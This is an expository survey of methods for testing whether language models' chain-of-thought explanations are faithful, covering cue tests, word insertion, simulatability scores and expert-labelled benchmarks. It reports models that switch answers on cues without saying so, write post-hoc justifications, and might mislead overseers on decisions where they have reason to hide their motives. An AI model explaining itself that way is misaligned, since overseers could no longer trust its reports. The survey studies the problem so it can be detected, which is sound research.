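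Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the effect of such filters:

rate among kept cases − rate among all cases = Cov(*A*, *C*) ÷ *P*(*C* = 1)

Here *A* is 1 if a case passes the test and 0 otherwise, *C* is 1 if the researchers keep the case and 0 otherwise, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when cases that pass are more likely to be kept. Pan and Pan derive the formula for studies that keep only correct answers, where the filter raised one model's score on arithmetic tasks by 7.4 percentage points. The formula is plain algebra, so it also holds when researchers keep only the cases where the model switches its answer. If the first version of the imaginary model also mentions the cue in 49 of the 70 cases where it does not switch, its mention rate over all 100 questions is 61%. The covariance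 is then 0.12 − 0.61 × 0.30 = −0.063. Dividing by 0.30 gives −0.21, which matches the 21-point difference between the 40% mention rate when the model switches and the 61% rate overall.

The 61% also counts mentions of cues that had no effect, so it isn't a better measure of faithfulness. A more useful figure to report alongside the score is the share of all cued questions on which the model follows the cue without mentioning it, which is 18% for both versions in the example.

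These two measures can give very different results in practice. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, three types of cue on 2,376 school science questions. The cues were a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options in some worked examples and then the cued option.

| Cue | Switched | Switched silently | Share of switches | Share of all questions |
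|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,427 | 1,181 | 83% | 50% |
| Metadata | 2,282 | 2,272 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Black squares | 69 | 69 | 100% | 3% |

By the usual score, explanations are least faithful when the cue is a black square. But the professor cue led the model to switch to the cued option without mentioning the cue on 17 times as many questions as the black squares did.

Some of the 69 switches may also be accidental. If any change to the prompt made the model choose a different option on 9% of questions, and each of the three alternatives was equally likely, about 3% of answers would move to the cued option by chance. The cue's suggestion would not have caused those switches, so a faithful explanation would not need to mention it. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where a random change is unlikely to produce the cued answer, and by keeping only questions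 that the model answers correctly without the cue.

Some recent studies report separate rates for using a cue and acknowledging it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests a way of altering a model's internal activations to make it acknowledge cues more often. For Gemma 3 12B, acknowledgement rose from 0.47 to 0.54, use of the cue barely changed (0.71 to 0.70), and use without acknowledgement fell from 0.48 to 0.42. The acknowledgement rate alone could not have shown that fall.

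### Cues that arrive through tools

Models that work as agents also read emails, notes and search results, which might sway their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on open-ended requests where the cue was a person's leaning, such as liberal or conservative. They put the same text in either the user's message or a tool's output. The text either summarized the leaning plainly or gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. A chain of thought counted as acknowledging the cue only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer.

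All 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the leaning. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

This design gives weaker evidence that the cue caused the answer than a multiple-choice test does. Answers matched the cued leaning between 43% and 58% of the time. If every answer took one of two sides, a model unaffected by the cue would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. Still, some of the answers they count as following a tool cue without mentioning it may come from models unaffected by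 the cue.

### Inserting a word

A related test adds an ordinary word instead of a suggestion about the answer. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues applied it to free-text explanations in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In one of their examples, a man in a black suit plays an instrument, and the model must compare this with "A tall person in a suit." It answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the researchers change the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains, "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation does not mention it.

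Atanasova and colleagues found such words by training a second model to propose insertions and by trying random adjectives and adverbs. For one model on one set of common-sense questions, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 67% of inputs. In 88% of these cases, they found an explanation that omitted the inserted text, so the test detected an unfaithful explanation for 59% of all inputs, their highest rate.

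Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. It depends on how well the search finds influential words, and trying more insertions can only raise it. An inserted word may also cause the model to base its answer on another part of the sentence. They expect this to be rare but did not test it.

### Explanations that mention everything

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out an easy way to pass the word-insertion test. A model that copies the whole input as its explanation always includes the inserted word, so the test finds no unfaithful explanations, even though the copy doesn't tell a reader which words mattered.

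They also object to counting only changed answers. A word that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% may change the answer and so count as influential, while a word that raises it from 1% to 49% does not count.

Their alternative measures the effect of each insertion by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. They then calculate the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. A high correlation requires explanations to mention influential words and leave out the others. The two tests give different pictures of Llama 2 70B, which wrote its explanations after its answers:

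| Dataset | Influential words omitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Sentences that break common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look best on the original test and worst on the new one. They often repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

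Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, studied this effect of length in 62 models. They used a simpler correlation, calculated from the answers without the probabilities, and treated each explanation as a detector of influential words. The invented example below shows why. Researchers make 1,000 insertions, and 100 of them change the answer.

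| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.27 |
| Long | 80 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 0.07 |
| Copy of the input | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | undefined |

The original test ranks the long explanations above the concise ones and the copies above both. But the extra length adds no information about which words mattered. Using the concise explanations for a random third of the questions and copying the input for the rest would also mention 80% of the influential words and 70% of the others, just as the long explanations do.

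The correction for length builds on this idea. Siegel and colleagues asked each instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow instructions) for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and calculated an AUROC for each model. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.65 for the concise explanations alone and stays the same when the long ones are added.

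On this measure, larger models did better within each family. On ECQA, instruction-tuned models seemed more faithful than models that only imitated human explanations, but they seemed less faithful on e-SNLI. Much of the difference came from length, because the imitating models copied the style of the human examples, which are long in ECQA and short in e-SNLI.

A high correlation may not be good evidence of faithfulness, even when the explanations are concise. Siegel and colleagues note that a model might learn to mention the words that would matter to a person. If those words also influence its answers, its explanations will score well even if it has no access to its own reasoning. The test would then measure plausibility on tasks where plausible and faithful explanations happen to agree.

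### The case against the cue test

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the cue test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three datasets and the three cues described above. In every combination, the explanations did not acknowledge the cue in at least 80% of the switched cases. With two larger models, the lowest such rate was 65%.

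They then applied two other metrics to the chains the cue test had flagged. For Llama 3.2 3B with black squares, replacing a flagged chain with "..." changed the answer in 29% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset. FUR, the unlearning method, classed at least half of that model's eligible chains as faithful for every dataset and cue. In other cases, the metrics classed far fewer chains as faithful. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor cue on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither metric classed any of the 83 flagged chains as faithful.

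These disagreements do not show that the cue test was wrong, since an answer can depend on reasoning that leaves out the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis addresses the more specific claim that chains which omit the cue are only post-hoc reasoning. It splits the cue's effect into a *direct effect*, which bypasses the written reasoning, and an *indirect effect*, which passes through it. Suppose the cued option has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and chain. Adding the cue but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Removing the cue but using the chain the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30.

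With the professor cue, all three small models showed an indirect effect above zero on every dataset, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata cue and smaller for the black-squares cue. So chains that didn't mention the cue often still influenced the answer.

However, the chain can be misleading even when the cue's effect is indirect. The cue may lead the model to write a bad argument for C, which then pushes it further towards C. Some of the paper's examples look like this. After seeing a cue, one model introduced factual errors, and another reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. Garcia found that small models often repeat an answer stated in the chain, so some of the effect may also come from copying.

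The judge that looked for acknowledgements is another weak point. It agreed with Zaman and Srivastava's own labels in 80 of 100 cases, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that the researchers found 16 acknowledgements and that the judge found only 5 of them, while wrongly reporting 9 others. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have agreed in 84 cases. The judge found no acknowledgement in 86% of cases, close to the researchers' 84%, because its missed and false acknowledgements almost cancel out (a later section covers how to correct for these errors). Its verdicts on single chains are less reliable than this overall rate. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the comparison with the other metrics using only chains that contained no words from the cue, and the overall trends did not change.

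### Drawing more samples

If models omit a cue because an explanation has to be selective, they might mention it on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava test this with *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* explanations acknowledges the cue. They generate 128 answers to a question and keep the *n* that switch to the cued option. If *c* of these acknowledge the cue, then

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

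where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose all 128 answers switch and 8 of them acknowledge the cue. A single explanation has a probability of 8 ÷ 128, or about 0.06, of doing so. For 16 explanations, the probability that all of them omit the cue is C(120, 16) ÷ C(128, 16), or about 0.33, so faithful@16 is about 0.67.

With the professor cue, the average for Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More samples helped the small models very little with the metadata and black squares cues. Qwen3-32B improved with all three cues, but most with the professor cue.

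One objection is that a mention of the cue in one explanation does not make the other 15 faithful. In the worked example, 120 of the 128 explanations still omit it, and a user normally reads only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if the measure only picked out lucky samples, it should rise similarly for every type of cue. This reply is weak because different curves for different cues may only reflect different rates of mention. On any question where some but not all explanations mention the cue, faithful@*k* must rise with *k*, and it stays at zero where none do.

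The rise does show that a model that omits the cue in one explanation may mention it in another for the same question. If a model always acknowledged the cue on 6% of questions and never on the others, faithful@*k* would stay at 0.06 however many samples the researchers drew. The professor results therefore show that models can often report the cue on questions where a single explanation would probably omit it. They do not support the paper's suggestion that tight length limits cause the omissions, because drawing more samples does not loosen the limit on any single explanation. For metadata and black squares, the results provide little evidence that the small models could report the cue at all.

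### What silence about a cue shows

An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) classifies the failure this way. The conclusion is safer for a large set of changed answers than for a single one, which may have changed by chance.

Whether the explanation is also false depends on what it claims. A model that gives chemical reasons for C may really have weighed the chemistry, with the professor's opinion making the difference, or it may have chosen C because of the professor and found the reasons afterwards. In either case, it would switch to C without mentioning the professor. For its own test cases, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) treats it as established that the model switched without mentioning the cue, but treats the claim that the model chose its answer first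 as an inference.

A reasonable argument for the harsher reading is that the same model did not choose C when given the question without the cue, so the chemistry alone was apparently not enough. An explanation that presents the chemistry as proof of C therefore overstates its role. The argument is weaker when the explanation only lists points in favour of C, since those points may have contributed to the answer.

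Further evidence could show that the explanation is false. Researchers could move the cue to option D and see whether the model now gives the same chemistry as a reason for D. They could look for statements that the model ignored the professor, which its change of answer would contradict. They could also measure the cue's influence inside the model, as *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tries to do by altering internal activations. That comparison used only 30 chains of thought, nine of them from changed answers, which is too few to show whether the cue's influence is stronger when the model acknowledges it.

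An explanation's omissions can matter even if every reason it gives is true. Suppose a model considers a loan applicant's income, debts and postcode, and rejects the application because of the postcode. An explanation that mentions only income and debts would leave out what someone checking for discrimination needs to know.

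## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour

Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs. If the loan model's explanation had mentioned the postcode, a reader could have guessed that the same applicant might be approved with a different address. An explanation that mentions only income and debts gives no reason to expect that.

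These tests do not need a cue that misleads the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider this a major advantage because they expect cues to mislead more capable models less often, which would leave cue tests with few cases to score. In 2026, however, Young still found thousands of cases in which open-weight models switched their answers in response to a cue.

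### Why the test needs a different question

A simulator, which may be a person or another language model, receives a question and the model's answer. It then predicts the model's answer to a second question, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without. *Simulatability* is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without. If the simulator gets 60 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 72 right with them, simulatability is 12 percentage points.

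*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect the same model to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader. The paper measures only the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation, so an explanation gets credit even for predictions that would have been right without it.

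The second question has to differ from the first because an explanation can reveal the answer it explains, a problem called *answer leakage*. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told models to end their explanations with "So the answer is" and then yes or no. A simulator predicting the answer to the same question could copy that word and be right every time, whatever reasons came before it. Deleting the last sentence would not be enough, because the reasons themselves can reveal the answer. For example, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" suggests the answer "contradiction".

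A simulator can repeat the first answer if the second question is too similar, while a question that is too different tests general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation cannot help a simulator that has no information about what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

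### An early negative result

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an automated simulatability benchmark built from yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Each topic has 15 scenarios with five blanks each, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a simulator cannot do well just by averaging the answers to questions it has seen.

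The questions have no objectively right answer. If they were calculus questions, for example, an explanation that taught calculus would help a simulator predict a competent model's answers even if it didn't describe the model.

GPT-4 served as the simulator. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions, with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that the model would answer yes. It received no explanation of the test question itself, since that could have revealed the model's answer.

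Mills and colleagues tested whether four kinds of explanation helped predict the behaviour of two small models. Two were highlight methods, based on attention and gradients. The third was the model's own free-text reasoning, and the fourth was a similar question to which the model had given a clearly different answer. None consistently improved the predictions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average prediction error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.08 without them and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

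GPT-4, the simulator, predicted better when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations known to be correct, so it was able to use a good explanation. But the models being explained were weak even for 2023, and GPT-4 was also given ten answers to similar questions, which may have left little for an explanation to add.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues found a clear benefit from explanations with newer models. They used seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The second question in the pair describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Using real records avoids impossible combinations of features. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each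 dataset, with five language models as simulators.

Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the simulators were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them. NSG is therefore (0.8144 − 0.7118) ÷ (1 − 0.7118), or 35.6%. With explanations, the simulators made about 10 fewer errors per 100 predictions, down from about 29.

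All 18 models had a positive NSG, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows five of them.

| Explained model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models scored higher, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. A lower NSG does not necessarily mean worse explanations. Simulators did equally well with explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 32B, and Claude's NSG is lower only because its answers were easier to predict without explanations.

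NSG also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved and again killed the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would continue straight again.

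Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The definition does not require any simulator to have predicted correctly before reading the explanation, so the figure may include hard cases that the simulators would have got wrong anyway.

### Where the gain comes from

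When a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly. A simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. Some of the rest may be due to the simulators, which were not the most capable models available.

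The five simulators broadly agreed on how to rank the explained models, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the results did not depend on a single simulator. The gain shrank as the second input became less similar to the first, as one would expect if explanations mainly describe how a model treats similar cases.

The most informative control replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations helped only by adding general information about heart disease or incomes, the substitutes should have worked just as well. They worked slightly less well, with NSG falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The drops for the other three families were between these two.

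Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations helped more than substitutes from a model that knew only the question and the answer, and the difference is statistically reliable. But the substitutes still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. That shared part of the gain is weak evidence that the explained model was reporting its own reasoning, though the explanations could still be faithful, since an outsider can guess the right reason.

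Even the remaining difference may have another cause. A model that generally treats age as important will tend to rely on age when it answers and mention age when it explains. Its explanation would then help predict its behaviour better than an outsider's would, even without using any information about how the model reached that particular answer.

### Human readers

Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models. They wrote follow-ups to StrategyQA questions in seven ways, such as by replacing a key term or adding a supporting fact. In the human study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without explanations and then with them.

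The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the volunteers may also have benefited from seeing the questions a second time. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

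Language models appeared to benefit far more. The average gain was about 15 points with GPT-4.1 as the simulator and about 30 with GPT-3.5. But these simulators could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as a wrong prediction. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for one set of follow-up questions, with GPT-4's chains of thought as the explanations.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
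|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |

Much of the 15-point gain comes from GPT-4.1 guessing more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from 77.6% to about 85%, which would halve the gain. The volunteers had to guess every time, so their two-point gain can't be compared with the published figures for models.

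How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method from yes-or-no questions to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict the model's news summaries but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions.

### Explanations that generate their own tests

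In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the second question does not depend on what the explanation says. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) instead derives test cases from each explanation. Its benchmark has 41 scenarios from Crafter, a survival game. A language model agent explains the behaviour of separate game-playing models. One of these models seeks diamonds, another hoards items and a third avoids attacking monsters.

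An evaluator model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim, a change to the game and the action the player should then take. For example, if the explanation is that the player is making a pickaxe because it lacks one, the evaluator might add a pickaxe to the inventory and predict a different action. The benchmark runs the player in the altered game, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

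Kim and colleagues also propose a method that alters the game to check each claim before including that claim in the explanation. It scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the best alternative. Part of this advantage may come from the method checking claims with the same kind of test the benchmark uses to score them, much as LIME may benefit when deletion is the test.

A bigger difficulty is that different explanations are tested on different predictions. Suppose one explanation is only that the player drinks when it is thirsty and near water. Its five predictions might all concern thirst and all be right, for a score of 1.0. Another explanation covers the player's whole plan for finding diamonds, and three of its five predictions are right, for a score of 0.6. A reader may still learn much more about the player from the second explanation.

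Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simple explanations may get easier tests, and recommend reading the score alongside a rating of informativeness. Their method's explanations were rated about as informative as the alternatives (0.90), which counts against the idea that they scored higher because they contained less information. But a language model gave that rating by reading the text, so the rating does not measure how much of the player's behaviour the explanation covers. Giving every explanation the same test inputs would remove the problem, because an explanation about thirst would not help on inputs where thirst is irrelevant.

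### From prediction to faithfulness

Simulatability results support a claim about faithfulness only through a chain of premises:

1. Simulators predict the model's answers better with the explanation than without it.
2. They do so because of what the explanation says about this model.
3. What it says correctly identifies the factors that the model's answers depend on.
4. An explanation that identifies those factors describes the process that produced the answer.

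The experiments by Mayne and colleagues show that the first premise holds on average when the simulators are language models, but Hong and Roth's study does not settle whether it holds when they are people. The evidence only partly supports the second premise, given how well other models' explanations worked.

The test can fail completely when the simulator shares the model's tendencies. Suppose both treat older patients as more likely to have heart disease, and the explanation says only that "the overall profile suggests heart disease". Without the explanation, the simulator assumes the model will repeat its first answer, and predicts correctly for 70 of 100 new patients. With it, the simulator assesses each profile, relies on age as the model does, and predicts correctly for 85. NSG is 50%, yet the explanation never mentions age, and a reader without the same tendency would learn nothing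 from it. Using simulators from several companies reduces this risk, but models trained on similar text may still share tendencies. In Hong and Roth's study, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The third premise is uncertain because related factors often change together. For example, low-paid employees tend to hold junior positions. If a model relies on seniority but its explanation cites salary, a simulator will still predict well on pairs of employees who differ in both. The error can show up only in pairs that differ in only one of the two.

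The fourth premise fails because different processes can give identical answers, as the two addition programs did. For example, a model might use division to check whether a product code is divisible by 9, and accept the code if it is, while its explanation describes adding up the digits and checking whether the total is divisible by 9. A simulator that does not know the rule might be right half the time without the explanation, but it would always be right with it. NSG would then be 100%, which Mayne and colleagues describe as perfectly faithful, even though the model never performed the calculation described. No choice of test codes could reveal the mismatch, because the two methods agree on every whole number.

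A low score is not proof of unfaithfulness either. Mills and colleagues call simulatability a necessary condition for explanations that are both faithful and complete, so a faithful explanation that covers only part of the process can fail. A simulator may also struggle to use a long one. Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations written for users, averaging 135 words, had a higher NSG than the same Qwen models' chains of thought, which averaged 722. (A later section tests simulatability on explanations whose faithfulness is known.)

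### Is prediction enough?

Overseers might reasonably reply that prediction is what they need. Warehouse staff who want to know which codes the model will accept can use the digit rule just as well as the true one. Mayne and colleagues similarly argue that people value explanations mainly for showing how a model behaves on inputs like the one explained.

This is a good reason to measure predictive value, but it makes the claim of faithfulness unnecessary. If prediction is the only goal, another model's explanation that provides 90% of the benefit is nearly as good as the model's own. Evaluators should also compare the explanation with other ways of predicting behaviour, such as looking up the model's answers to ten similar questions, as the simulator in ALMANACS could.

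Faithfulness matters more when someone has to repair the model or predict its behaviour in untested conditions. If the model's division started to fail on very long codes, an engineer who believed the explanation would look for a fault in how it adds digits instead. Overseers also worry about models that have an incentive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive to do so, and warn that an average score may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious. A model could explain thousands of routine decisions well enough to earn a high NSG and still mislead overseers about the few where it had an incentive to hide its reasons.

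## Labels assigned by human experts and model judges

FaithCoT-Bench, which Shen and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, is designed to assess whether a particular chain of thought can be trusted. A good average score on a prediction test does not show this. Two experts labeled the benchmark's chains, and their labels serve as the answer key for automated detectors. Some of these detectors are *judges*, language models that read the chain and give a verdict. The benchmark's quality depends on how well the experts can tell from a text how a model reached its answer.

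### How the experts labelled the chains

The benchmark has 100 logic questions from LogiQA, 100 algebra problems from AQuA, 100 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, and 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. Shen and colleagues call the resulting set of over 1,000 labelled chains FINE-CoT. The experts worked in three rounds:

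1. Each expert labelled every chain independently and recorded a confidence level. For an unfaithful chain, they also gave a reason and marked the steps responsible.
2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, and drew up a list of specific signs of unfaithfulness.
3. They checked each other's labels against the list and discarded any case on which they still disagreed.

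Cohen's kappa ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across the four domains, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Shen and colleagues call this the final agreement. If they calculated it after the discussions, it overstates how much two experts working separately would agree, and discarding the unresolved cases would raise it further. The paper's counts cover 1,183 of the 1,512 chains that four models could have produced from 378 questions. Invalid outputs may explain part of the difference.

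The experts recognised two causes of unfaithfulness, each with four signs. Post-hoc reasoning accounts for 42% of the unfaithful chains. Spurious reasoning chains, which look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer, account for the other 58%.

| Cause | Sign | What the text looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Selective explanation | It supports the chosen option at length and neglects the others |
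| Post-hoc | Opaque analysis of other options | It dismisses them with little or no reasoning |
| Post-hoc | Revised conclusions | It changes earlier steps to fit the final answer |
| Post-hoc | Unsupported confidence | It expresses certainty without enough evidence |
| Spurious | Step skipping | It jumps to a conclusion without the steps in between |
| Spurious | Unjustified reversal | It overturns an earlier claim without a reason |
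| Spurious | Weak or irrelevant justification | Its steps have little to do with the options |
| Spurious | Invalid reasoning | Most of its steps are incoherent or irrelevant |

Step skipping was the most common sign (24% of cases), followed by selective explanation (20%).

The last sign conflicts with the experts' instructions, which define a chain as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning, "even if some steps contain factual or logical errors". If a model reasoned badly throughout and reported its reasoning accurately, its chain would be faithful by that definition but would also match the description of invalid reasoning.

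### One labelled chain

In one case from TruthfulQA, the question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. Two of the options are versions of "Cessation Of Motor Activity", and option B is that the word did not stand for anything. In its chain of thought, the model traces "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and notes that the meaning has stayed the same in English. It concludes that the word did not stand for "cessation of motor activity" or any other phrase, and correctly chooses B.

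The experts labelled this chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its previous reasoning without explanation, but it doesn't seem to overturn anything. If English took the word from Greek, the word is not an abbreviation of an English phrase, so the conclusion follows. Perhaps the experts thought that a word meaning "deep sleep" does stand for something. Even then, the flaw they found in the argument would not be evidence that the model reached B some other way.

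Another published label is easier to defend. The question asks for the surname of a "Bernie" who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act in New York, and the model correctly chose "Goetz". Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a subway train in 1984, but the chain describes a woman biting a man on a subway train in 1987. A reader can reasonably suspect that the model recalled the name and then invented a story to support it. The reason the experts gave, however, was that the chain presents several candidates without explaining the final choice.

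### Eleven detectors

Shen and colleagues used the labels to grade eleven detectors. One judge reads the whole chain and assesses whether it reflects the model's reasoning, while another checks each step for errors. Five detectors alter the chain or the order of the answer options and check whether the answer changes. Answer tracing checks whether the model's confidence in its answer rises as the chain proceeds, and information gain measures how much the question affects the probability of the chain's text. The other two are random guessing and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is.

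The table averages the published F1 scores over the four sets of questions. Three of the detectors have no scores for the closed models.

| Detector | Llama and Qwen | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain judge | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Step judge | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Added mistakes | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Answer tracing | 0.47 | – |
| Early answering | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.25 |
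| Paraphrase | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Option shuffling | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Information gain | 0.38 | – |
| Removed steps | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity | 0.37 | – |

The whole-chain judge has a clear lead, but the other detectors need a stronger baseline than random guessing. By the paper's counts, 389 of the 1,183 chains were unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every chain would have a precision of 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.50. Averaged over all four models, the whole-chain judge gets 0.62, the step judge 0.55 and added mistakes 0.45. None of the remaining detectors averages above 0.50. The comparison is approximate because the detectors' scores are averages of separate F1 scores, while the baseline is a single pooled score, but it suggests that most of the detectors were less useful by this measure than flagging every chain.

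Flagging every chain with a wrong answer would do slightly better still, with an F1 of 0.52. It would catch 204 of the 389 unfaithful chains and wrongly flag 189 faithful ones. This method is not a practical detector because it requires knowing the correct answers, but it shows how much of a score might come from spotting mistakes.

A high F1 on one set of questions can also be misleading. Answer tracing had an F1 of 0.76 for Llama on the biomedical questions, the best result for any detector other than a judge, with an accuracy of 64.3%. These figures imply that at least 57% of the chains were unfaithful, so flagging every chain would have given an F1 of at least 0.73. They also imply a kappa of no more than 0.19.

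Shen and colleagues conclude from the lower scores on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini that stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains. The table gives little support for this. Random guessing also did worse on those two models, as would be expected if fewer of their chains were unfaithful. The whole-chain judge beat guessing by 0.32 on the open models and by 0.28 on the closed ones.

Some of the judge's published figures are inconsistent. For GPT-4o-mini on algebra, the paper reports an accuracy of 63.0%, an F1 of 0.545 and a kappa of 0.46, but kappa cannot exceed 0.33 with that accuracy and F1. The prompt allowed the judge to answer "uncertain", and the researchers may have excluded those answers from some of the measures.

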